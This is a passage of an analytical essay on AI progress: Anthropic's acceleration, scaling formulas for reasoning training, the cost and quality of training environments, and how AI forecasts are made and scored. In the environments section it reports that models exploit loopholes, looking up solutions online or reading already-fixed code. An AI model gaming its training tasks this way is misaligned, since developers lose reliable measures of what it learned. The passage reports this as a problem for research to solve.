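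A bigger model is a good candidate explanation for the rest. Mythos is larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus and Sonnet models, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic had expanded or improved its pretraining. Ord argues that a much bigger training run usually brings a one-time jump, and that allowing for it reduces the acceleration from 1.9 times the old pace to about 1.4. For example, if the old pace was 10 points a year and the latest year brought 19, with 5 of those from the jump, the underlying pace is 14.

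The unreleased models are the main evidence against a single jump. METR had scores for three internal models whose training finished between July and October 2026, and adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9. thezvi thinks they rule out a single step at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate, which the public scores alone could support. But they are only a few points within a few months, and the scores come from Anthropic's private version of the index. METR also tried other statistical methods, different benchmarks and leaving out certain models, and almost every version still gave an acceleration near twofold. Those checks make a calculation error less likely, but they don't make up for the missing years of data. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that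 Anthropic left unredacted.

METR's scores also cover only tasks that are easy to grade. Records of real work would be a useful check, but Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic hasn't released anything as detailed as OpenAI's data.

For now, a larger model and human research are the most likely causes of the first part of Anthropic's acceleration. AI assistance is more plausible as a main cause for the models trained since the summer. The case that late reasoning training caused the acceleration is weaker than the case for reasoning training at OpenAI in 2024. AI assistance and reasoning training could also both have contributed, since Claude may be helping researchers improve reinforcement learning. METR asked how much AI help sped up the research, while nostalgebraist's reading concerns the training method that improved.

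Future scores should help show whether Anthropic's faster pace comes mainly from a late start on reasoning training or from AI assistance. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. If the late start is the main cause, Anthropic's pace should slow too. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should keep increasing as the tools improve, unless something such as a shortage of computing power holds it back.

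### An experiment that would settle it

A developer could measure the effect of reasoning training directly by keeping two versions of each new base model, one with the training and one without. Testers would give both the same new problems and the same number of tokens, at several budgets. The untrained version could spend its tokens on many attempts and a majority vote. Repeating this for successive generations would show whether reasoning training gave a one-time jump or changed the rate of progress. Here are two invented outcomes:

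| Generation | Without reasoning training | With it, if the effect is constant | With it, if the effect grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 138 | 138 |
| 2 | 135 | 143 | 149 |
| 3 | 140 | 148 | 160 |

In the third column, reasoning training adds 8 points once, and better base models produce all the later progress. In the fourth, its effect grows from 8 points to 14 and then 20, which more than doubles the gain per generation. Comparing a single pair of models, such as V3 and R1, can't distinguish these cases because the two columns start with the same number.

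The version without reasoning training would still need ordinary fine-tuning, so that it didn't score lower just for failing to follow instructions. Its mid-training data would also have to exclude chains of thought from earlier reasoning models, or it would already have much of the effect the test is meant to measure. Some of these chains of thought would probably remain in the web pages used for pretraining. A third version, with mid-training on such chains of thought but no reinforcement learning, would test Millidge's 80% estimate.

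The extra cost should be modest for a developer that already has the base models, since all the versions share the expensive pretraining. Publishing the differences in score would also reveal much less about methods than publishing the evidence Anthropic redacted. But the experiment couldn't measure how much AI assistance had sped up the research, because better tools would improve the base models as well as the reasoning training. Measuring that would take a separate trial in which similar research teams worked with and without AI help, using equal compute.

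## Estimating how far reasoning training can still scale

Further gains from reasoning training depend on how quickly developers can increase its compute, how much each increase still improves a model, and whether there are enough good problems to train on. In May 2025 Epoch AI predicted that growth in reasoning-training compute would soon slow. OpenAI had used ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for o1, which came out four months earlier, while total training compute at the frontier was growing about fourfold a year. Reasoning training is part of that total, so it could grow faster than the total only while its share was small.

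Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year. If the total grows fourfold in the same year, the share that goes to reasoning training grows 250-fold. Starting from a share of $s$, it would take up the whole total after

$$T=12\times\frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln 250}\ \text{months}$$

With a starting share of 1%, the estimate is ten months, and with 0.1% it is 15. Developers publish little about the starting share, but getting it wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by only five months. Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning used roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute of the largest training runs at the time. A model's share could not be inferred from its benchmark scores. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning scored well after reinforcement learning that used less than 0.01% as much compute as its pretraining, but it had first learned from worked answers by OpenAI's o3-mini.

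On these figures, the fast growth would end within about a year, perhaps by 2026. A tenfold increase would then take 20 months instead of four. Epoch AI thought that progress in reasoning models might slow as well, though it said better data and algorithms could keep that progress going.

### What happened in 2026

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), one of the clearest disclosures of training compute, reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model. Composer 1.5 used more compute after pretraining than during it. If the two stages had used equal compute, another twentyfold increase in reinforcement learning would have raised total training compute about tenfold.

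Cursor changed the base model instead. For Composer 2 it took Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, and gave it extra pretraining on code. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower pretraining loss led to better results from reinforcement learning. Composer 2.5 uses the same base, but Cursor then plans to train a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute. Epoch AI expected this pattern, in which reinforcement learning catches up quickly and further growth then has to come from more total compute. But Cursor is a small developer gaining access to SpaceXAI's data centre, so it can still make jumps in compute that the largest companies can't.

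The timing at the frontier is much less clear. xAI suggested that reinforcement learning had matched pretraining by Grok 4, but equal chip time does not mean equal computation. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips run at 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, where much of the time is spent generating answers. At the midpoints of these ranges, reinforcement learning performs half as many FLOP as pretraining in the same chip time. Epoch AI also describes xAI's public statements about Grok 4's training as often vague.

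The limit on later growth is better documented. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Across the industry, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Spending is an imperfect guide to FLOP because newer chips do more per dollar, and the same budgets also pay for experiments and serving customers. Even so, no large developer could keep increasing its reinforcement learning compute a thousandfold a year.

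Thousandfold yearly growth in reinforcement learning compute gives a developer three tenfold increases a year, while fourfold growth gives only 0.6. If each tenfold increase added the same number of points to a model's capability score, the yearly gain from extra reinforcement learning would fall by four-fifths. But in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored within a point of the existing trend for reasoning models.

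Perhaps reinforcement learning still had room to catch up, or other improvements filled the gap. There is some evidence for the second explanation, since OpenAI's base models began to get much better again with GPT-5.3, and Epoch AI thinks better algorithms and more varied tasks have probably raised the returns to reinforcement learning since o3. The forecast was right about the limit on compute, but the record scores show no sign of the slowdown it predicted might follow.

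### A formula with a ceiling

How much a model gains from extra compute is easier to study in small public experiments. Khatri and colleagues describe the results of a training run with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

- $R(C)$ is the pass rate, meaning the share of sampled answers that are correct, after the run has used an amount $C$ of compute.
- $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start.
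- $A$ is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches but never exceeds.
- $C_{mid}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint.

With $R_0$ = 0.2, $A$ = 0.6 and $B$ = 1, the pass rate is 0.40 at $C_{mid}$, 0.56 at ten times that compute and 0.60 at a hundred times. The second tenfold increase therefore adds only three or four percentage points.

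The formula also shows why a short test can pick the wrong training recipe. The table compares the recipe above, with $C_{mid}$ set at 1,000 GPU hours, to an invented rival that starts more slowly but has a higher ceiling:

| Compute (GPU hours) | $A$ = 0.6, $C_{mid}$ = 1,000 | $A$ = 0.7, $C_{mid}$ = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 100,000 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

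A developer that stopped at 1,000 hours would choose the first recipe and lose nine points at full scale.

### What raised the ceiling in experiments

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU hours testing the formula. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, going through them several times. Every 100 steps, the model answered 1,000 problems kept out of training, 16 times each. They compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU hours and combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU hours.

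Calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, one of the largest improvements. The software that generates the answers and the software that updates the model round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This mismatch introduces an error into the ratio $\rho$ in the GRPO objective, which the added precision reduces.

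Two newer alternatives to the clipping rule of DAPO, the public variant of GRPO, also raised the performance ceiling. Longer answers and larger batches of problems raised it too, though both slowed improvement early in the run. A larger base model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling and passed the small model's performance with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute.

Other choices mostly affected speed. The model reached nearly the same ceiling with less compute when the chips generating answers and the chips used for training ran continuously instead of waiting for each other. The method of scaling the advantages also made little difference to the ceiling.

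However, it is hard to separate the choices that raise the ceiling from those that only speed up learning. When the researchers undid ScaleRL's choices one by one, most versions still reached about the same ceiling, including the one that went back to DAPO's rule. The more precise last layer also made little difference to the small model once the rest of the recipe was in place, although it still helped Scout. Apparently several of these choices protect against the same instabilities, so removing one does little harm while the others remain. A curve may therefore flatten because the recipe is faulty, and fitting the formula can't distinguish this from a limit on what reinforcement learning can teach.

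The formula also assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. The ceiling of 0.61 applies to one small model trained on one set. A frontier developer changes both with each generation, so its progress could continue even if every run levelled off.

### Predicting beyond the fitted data

Other researchers prefer a log-linear formula, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount:

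$$R(C)=R_0+b\,\log(C/C_{ref})$$

Here $C_{ref}$ is the compute at which the pass rate equals $R_0$, and $b$ sets the gain. The formula has no ceiling, so it must eventually fail, because a pass rate can't exceed 1. Over a short range, it is hard to distinguish from the S-curve. A log-linear curve that matches the first recipe in the table at its midpoint predicts 0.47 at double the compute, the same as the S-curve. At ten times the compute, the log-linear curve predicts 0.63 and the S-curve predicts 0.56. At a hundred times, they predict 0.86 and 0.60.

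Cheng and colleagues fitted both formulas to the first 200 training steps of their Qwen models, then continued training to step 350, for a total of nearly twice the compute used for the fit. The predictions were good for mathematics and average scores but much less reliable for programming and planning. Even with the same base model, the better formula depended on the training problems. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear formula, while the one trained on mathematics and programming began to level off, as the S-curve predicted.

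The other published checks don't extrapolate much further. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. For Scout, they fitted a curve to the first 16,000 hours and extended it to 45,000, a factor of 2.8. These results are good for a laboratory deciding whether to let a run continue, but they are little evidence about the tenfold and hundredfold increases that matter for the pace of AI progress over several years.

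Cheng and colleagues also summarise two other reports of orderly scaling from 2026. Tan and colleagues related the mathematical performance of Qwen2.5 models to model size, data and compute together, but they tested predictions only on problems from the same source as the training data. Meta reported that its Muse Spark model made log-linear gains on its training tasks as reinforcement-learning steps increased, but scores on training tasks can rise without improvement on other tasks.

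Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in a February 2026 interview that Anthropic saw log-linear gains on a wide variety of reinforcement-learning tasks, not just mathematics contests. Amodei has seen far more data than any outside researcher, but he has a commercial interest in continued scaling. His claim is compatible with the academic results, since the middle of an S-curve looks log-linear.

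### How much a long task can teach

Toby Ord expects diminishing returns for a different reason. In his October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he estimates how much information a model can receive from each token. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, learning the next token can provide at most about 16 bits. A partly trained model can already predict most of the text, so Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

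In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check, the model receives a single result at the end of each attempt. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is one bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that o3 wrote around a million tokens, which would mean less than one bit per million tokens. Pretraining offers roughly three million times as much.

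Longer tasks provide less information per token. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the time a task takes a person, and models' time horizons grow tenfold a year while reinforcement-learning compute grows fourfold, the number of full-length attempts a developer can run falls by a factor of 2.5 each year. Partial credit would help, because a score with many levels can carry more than one bit, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a score.

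These are upper limits on what a model can learn, and they ignore how useful the information is. Ord acknowledges that the exact wording of a hasty online comment is of little use, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task. For example, training raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 16% to 78% using at most 10.6 million bits of information, or 1.3 megabytes, with one bit for correctness and one for format on each of 5.3 million answers. By Ord's figure, ordinary pretraining would supply as much information in 3.5 million tokens, roughly 35 books, and nobody would expect 35 more books to raise a model's score by that much.

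The information limit is therefore a poor predictor of how much a model can improve at the tasks it practises. Ord attributes the success of reinforcement learning to the deep skill it produces in narrow areas. He points to DeepMind's game-playing systems, which became superhuman at single games but carried little over to others. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that no developer specifically targeted, so users of GPT-3 and GPT-4 kept discovering abilities that surprised even OpenAI. Ord expects fewer such surprises as more progress comes from reinforcement learning. The mixed evidence on transfer fits his account reasonably well, though low information per token is only one possible reason for poor transfer.

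### The supply of training environments

If skills transfer poorly, developers need many kinds of practice tasks. Even for a single skill, they need new tasks as the model improves. Barber and Denain collected views from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories. Several of them wanted tasks that the current model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A good collection also includes some tasks the model can't yet solve, because it may be able to learn them after mastering easier ones.

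Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though in rare cases a complex programming task can cost $20,000. A copy of a website for agents to practise on costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Customers who want exclusive use pay four to five times as much.

Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers also spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during training, so buying cheaper tasks can cost more overall if fewer of them are usable. For example, if half of all $200 tasks were usable, compared with 95% of $2,000 tasks, each usable task would cost $5,200 from the cheap supplier and about $4,600 from the expensive one, including compute.

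Interviewees said the main difficulty is making training environments of high enough quality. Models find loopholes, for example by looking up the solution online or reading a later version of a program in which the bug is already fixed. Closing the loopholes takes many rounds of testing. One laboratory researcher complained that many imitation websites are too buggy to be useful. Finding experts to write tasks is apparently easier than managing them and checking that they haven't had a language model do the work. Many of the interviewees sell environments and benefit if customers believe that quality is scarce, but researchers at AI laboratories had similar complaints.

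Money seems less likely to be the limit. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI's research compute for 2026 was projected to cost about $19 billion. At $1,000 per task, a developer could buy a million tasks for $1 billion, and using them at Mechanize's rate would take another $2.4 billion in compute. If reinforcement-learning compute then grew fourfold a year and compute spending per task stayed the same, the developer would need 4 million tasks the next year and 16 million the year after. Suppliers who already struggle to check their work would have to expand at that rate, unless AI systems took over much of the job.

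### Would better environments cause a jump?

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt argued against the prediction that capabilities would leap ahead once developers improved their training environments. People who made this prediction argued that developers had scaled up compute but wasted much of it on bad tasks in early environments. Greenblatt thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress since late 2024, so the existing trend included their effect. A steady trend is the sum of many advances that each look like a breakthrough to the people working on them, and progress would slow without new ones. Money and staff for environments also come from other projects that would have produced gains of their own.

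He gave a similar answer to the suggestion that developers had been botching their largest training runs. Even a fix that quadrupled effective compute, he argued, would amount to only about half a year of normal progress.

The strongest case for a jump is that AI systems might start building good environments for themselves, which would speed up the training of their successors. Greenblatt expected this to happen gradually, with models helping people long before they could do the work alone. He guessed that models would need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours to do the work mostly on their own, about six times the four hours shown for Claude Mythos Preview in the chart that Naam reproduced.

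Progress since then has mostly supported Greenblatt. The industry's record scores stayed on trend through September 2026 while developers were buying more and better environments. Anthropic's acceleration is a possible exception, and better environments may have contributed to it, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence about the causes. Greenblatt argued that the poor quality of the old environments was no reason to expect a breakthrough in making new ones, though he never ruled one out.

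### Telling a ceiling from a slowdown

Slower progress would not by itself show that reasoning training had reached a ceiling, since slower growth in compute would reduce the yearly gain even if the returns stayed the same. To find a ceiling, a tester has to measure the gain per tenfold increase on a single base model, using new problems and a fixed token budget:

| Observation | If there is a ceiling | If returns continue |
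|---|---|---|
| Gain from each further tenfold increase | Shrinks on many kinds of problem | Stays about the same |
| Effect of fresh tasks and a repaired recipe | Scores stay flat | Scores start rising again |
| Tasks that the model at first always fails | Still fails after long training | Starts to solve some of them |
| Effect of a better base model | Needed for any further gain | Adds to gains that were already continuing |

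Improvement only on the kinds of tasks used in training would be weak evidence of continued returns. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments with small batches, pass rates kept rising on unseen problems from the training dataset while scores on other benchmarks stagnated. Tests of skills that the developer didn't train for could reveal such limits, and would also check Ord's prediction that progress will be deep but narrow.

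Record scores on an index can't settle the question, because each new record-holder may have a better base model as well as more reinforcement learning. The most informative evidence would come from a developer fitting both formulas to the first tenth of a large run, publishing the predictions, and then finishing the run with a steady supply of new tasks. At ten times the fitted compute, the predictions could differ by several points, enough to tell the formulas apart on a test with a few thousand problems.

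## Making forecasts and scoring them

People who forecast AI progress extend a trend, model the inputs that drive it, or ask a panel for estimates. Each method involves a choice that can change the forecast by years. Enough forecasts have reached their target dates since 2025 to show which choices went wrong.

### Extending a trend

The simplest forecast assumes that a quantity will keep doubling at its recent rate. A time horizon of $H_0$ that doubles every $d$ months reaches $H_0\times 2^{m/d}$ after $m$ months.

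In May 2026 the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was about three hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives it as 3 hours 6 minutes, somewhat less than the four hours on the chart that Naam reproduced. Eighteen months later, in November 2027, it would be:

| Horizon in May 2026 | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
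|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 34 hours | 9 hours |
| 3 hours | 68 hours | 18 hours |
| 6 hours | 136 hours | 36 hours |

METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, and its estimate for models since 2023 is 131 days, which is close to four months. Using four months instead of seven raises the forecast 3.8-fold, while getting the starting value wrong by a factor of two only doubles or halves it. The error from the starting value stays the same size however far ahead the forecast reaches, but the gap between the two forecasts keeps widening, to about 14-fold after three years.

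The most important choice in fitting the trend is the start date, because the doubling time depends on it. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and most of his wrong forecasts predicted progress that was too slow.

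### Modelling the inputs

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, models what drives progress. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, offer a simple way to date it from coding uplift $u$, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. If $u-1$ doubles every $d$ months, the time remaining is

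$$T=d\,\log_2\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_0-1}$$

where $u_0$ is today's uplift and $u_{AC}$ is the uplift at the milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses in August 2026 were $u_0=2$, $d=5$ and $u_{AC}=20$, which give 21 months, or about May 2028. Raising $u_{AC}$ to 32 adds less than four months. Today's uplift matters far more. With 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey, the answer is 13 months. With 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study, it is 44. Kokotajlo treats that figure as roughly a lower bound, because METR thought that people who expected AI to help had been less willing to take part.

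The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) stretched the scenario to match the pace of 2025, which put the step from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project's full model also allows for slowing growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Asking a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its LEAP panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting world events). In spring 2026 it asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

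The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by the late 2050s.

When a panel makes the forecasts, the definition and wording of the event matter most. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first LEAP report over the framing of a question that asked people to predict the panel's own judgement, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Experts also spend little time on each answer. They took a median of 44 minutes to complete each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

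### The Olympiad forecasts

The Brier score is a standard way to mark a probability. It equals

$$(p-o)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, disagreed in 2021 about whether an AI would soon win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms: an AI that existed before the contest had to reach a gold-medal score within the time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%, while Yudkowsky gave it "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Google and OpenAI reached the gold threshold in July 2025, and according to a comment under the post, Christiano confirmed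 that the bet resolved "yes".

A 2022 tournament asked about the same achievement. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities, so all four forecasts can go side by side:

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Tournament AI experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
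| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |

All of them did badly, though Yudkowsky did better than the others. But an event with an 8% chance happens about one time in twelve, so one result can't show that Christiano's view of AI was wrong. Christiano had proposed a different measure in advance. Under it, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit if there was a gold, because he had given it twice the probability Christiano had, and Christiano would gain only an eighth of a bit if there wasn't.

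Luck in the choice of problems mattered too. Christiano gave an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems solved in 2025 were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved.

### Benchmarks, money and public opinion

Forecasters also underestimated progress on the tournament's other AI questions. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened on the Olympiad and three benchmarks, and the experts gave 24.6%. Over all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters did not beat a program that simply extended the current trend. But they expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

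LEAP repeated the mistake with time horizons. When its survey opened on 20 April 2026, the 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's old rate. On 8 May, METR published the result for Mythos, which was already nine-tenths of the way to 3.4 hours. The median expert also expected eight-hour tasks by 2030, although even a seven-month doubling time would reach that length by about March 2027.

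Experts also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a top score of 14% on its hard problems in 2026 and 33% in 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved about three more than experts had predicted for 2026.

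People who already expected fast progress did better. The AI Digest, a newsletter, surveyed 421 forecasters about 2025. Half of them expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure, end of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
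| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security contests | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Revenue was among forecasters' largest underestimates, so their errors don't divide simply into underestimated benchmarks and overestimated real-world effects. They underestimated revenue again in 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by December, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. The overestimates mostly concern how quickly people and institutions respond, as with public concern about AI.

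Optimistic forecasts can also miss their deadlines. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim came more than eight months too late and from a different model, so his forecast scores 0.36, which is still much better than the Olympiad forecasts. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for such a result, so their forecast has not yet missed a deadline.

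### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 described AI taking over AI research during 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing. They wanted a detailed, plausible story and knew that each added detail made the whole story less likely.

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year compared with a predicted $18 billion. The score on SWE-bench Verified was well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 compared with a predicted 85%. AI's benefit to software research was behind too, mainly because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

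The overall grade depends on the weighting. Weighting every prediction equally gives 75%, but nearly half of the predictions concern computing power. By August the grade had risen to 70–90%, partly because of new evidence and perhaps partly because the authors had dropped old predictions, including those about mid-2025 benchmark scores.

An accelerating scenario is also easiest to match at the beginning. One version of the AI 2027 trajectory puts the 80% coding horizon at about 120 hours (three working weeks) by the end of 2026, but doubling every four months from May would bring it to only about 12 hours.

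### The disagreement in late 2026

The AI Futures Project's timelines lengthened during 2025 and shortened in 2026. They shortened sharply in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. The main positions use different milestones:

| Milestone | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 (AI Futures) |
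| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 (AI Futures) |
| AGI | LEAP's definition, with a majority of the panel agreeing | 2050 (median expert), if before 2100 |

The first two forecasts, from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The panel did not assume this, and it answered in April and May, before METR's study.

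Differences in definition can't explain most of the gap. Outperforming the top experts is harder than outperforming a 90th-percentile professional, yet AI Futures gives the harder milestone at least a 35% chance before 2028. The surveyed experts' figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The cost limit and the need for the panel to agree could delay LEAP's date, but they are unlikely to delay it by decades.

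Some people at AI companies make forecasts close to those of AI Futures. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November, according to Inc. Russia, which doesn't give his definition of AGI. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction, but argues that it was imprecise and probably won't come true. Christiano, whose forecast about the Olympiad was too cautious, now expects very rapid progress soon and wants a pause, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Zvi puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

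Epoch AI warned in 2025 that reasoning gains might slow, and Naam argues that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* finds a much smaller gap, with horizons two or three times shorter on companies' internal tasks than on METR's. It also finds that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check, though its author had expected them to be four times longer. A forecast about "software tasks" can therefore be too slow or too fast, depending on which tasks it covers.

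The case for 2027 depends heavily on evidence from Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues take METR's study to mean that AI assistance already makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of reaching that speed-up by November. The model may have been too slow, but the surprise is also a reason to doubt the estimate, since Anthropic had METR redact the most compelling evidence behind it. Their other methods give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, but several of those also rely on Anthropic's figures or on staff judging their own speed-up. The evidence justifies a date earlier than the panel's spring forecast, but it doesn't yet justify treating 2027 as the expected date.

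### Writing a forecast that can be scored

A forecast can be scored if it names an event, a source, a date, the limits on tokens and tools, and a probability. Here is an invented one:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | Some model has an 80% time horizon of at least 35 hours |
| Source | METR's published results |
| Date | On or before 30 November 2027 |
| Limits | METR's standard software and tools, at most 20 million tokens per attempt |
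| Probability | 40% |

The 35-hour threshold lies between the two trend forecasts of 18 and 68 hours, so the result would help to choose between them. The forecast would score 0.36 if the horizon reached 35 hours and 0.16 if it did not.

Small differences in wording can decide the result. Christiano had to clarify whether his 8% covered AI built before the 2025 Olympiad or by the end of that year, according to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a copy of a prediction market. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* followed a question on the forecasting site Metaculus but dropped its requirement that the AI be open-source, which the winning systems didn't meet. *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* had clearer rules, which required human time limits and a report within a month of the contest, and allowed both ordinary and formal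 proofs.

The source used to score a forecast can also fail. METR has too few long tasks to measure a 35-hour horizon today. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category from its risk ratings in 2025, which left one of the AI Digest's questions without an answer. A forecaster should therefore name a second source in advance, or state that the forecast is void if the first one stops publishing.

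## Testing the assumption that skilled attacks are slow and scarce

Many organisations assume that few people can break into a well-run computer network and that those few need days or weeks for each attempt. A company that installs security updates once a month relies on this assumption, as does a small firm that thinks no expert would spend a week attacking it.

The argument that reasoning training undermines the assumption has four premises:

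| Premise | What would confirm it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training quickly raises ability on checkable tasks | A trained model does far better than its own base model on new tasks, with equal tokens | Most of the gain comes from other causes |
| Finding and using software flaws is such a task | Success on flaws published after the model's training ended | Success only on old, well-documented flaws |
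| Test results carry over to real systems | Break-ins at defended organisations, or success in tests with active defenders | Success rates collapse once defenders respond |
| The ability spreads before defenders adapt | Models that anyone can download catch up before organisations have repaired their systems | Repairs regularly finish first |

The first premise has good support for OpenAI's models in 2024 and weaker support for the gains of 2026. It is also the premise that matters least to defenders, since a network is no safer if the attacker's model improved through better pretraining. It matters more for forecasting, because hacking ability could rise faster than an index of general ability if training helps most where a computer can check the result.

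### Why finding flaws suits the training

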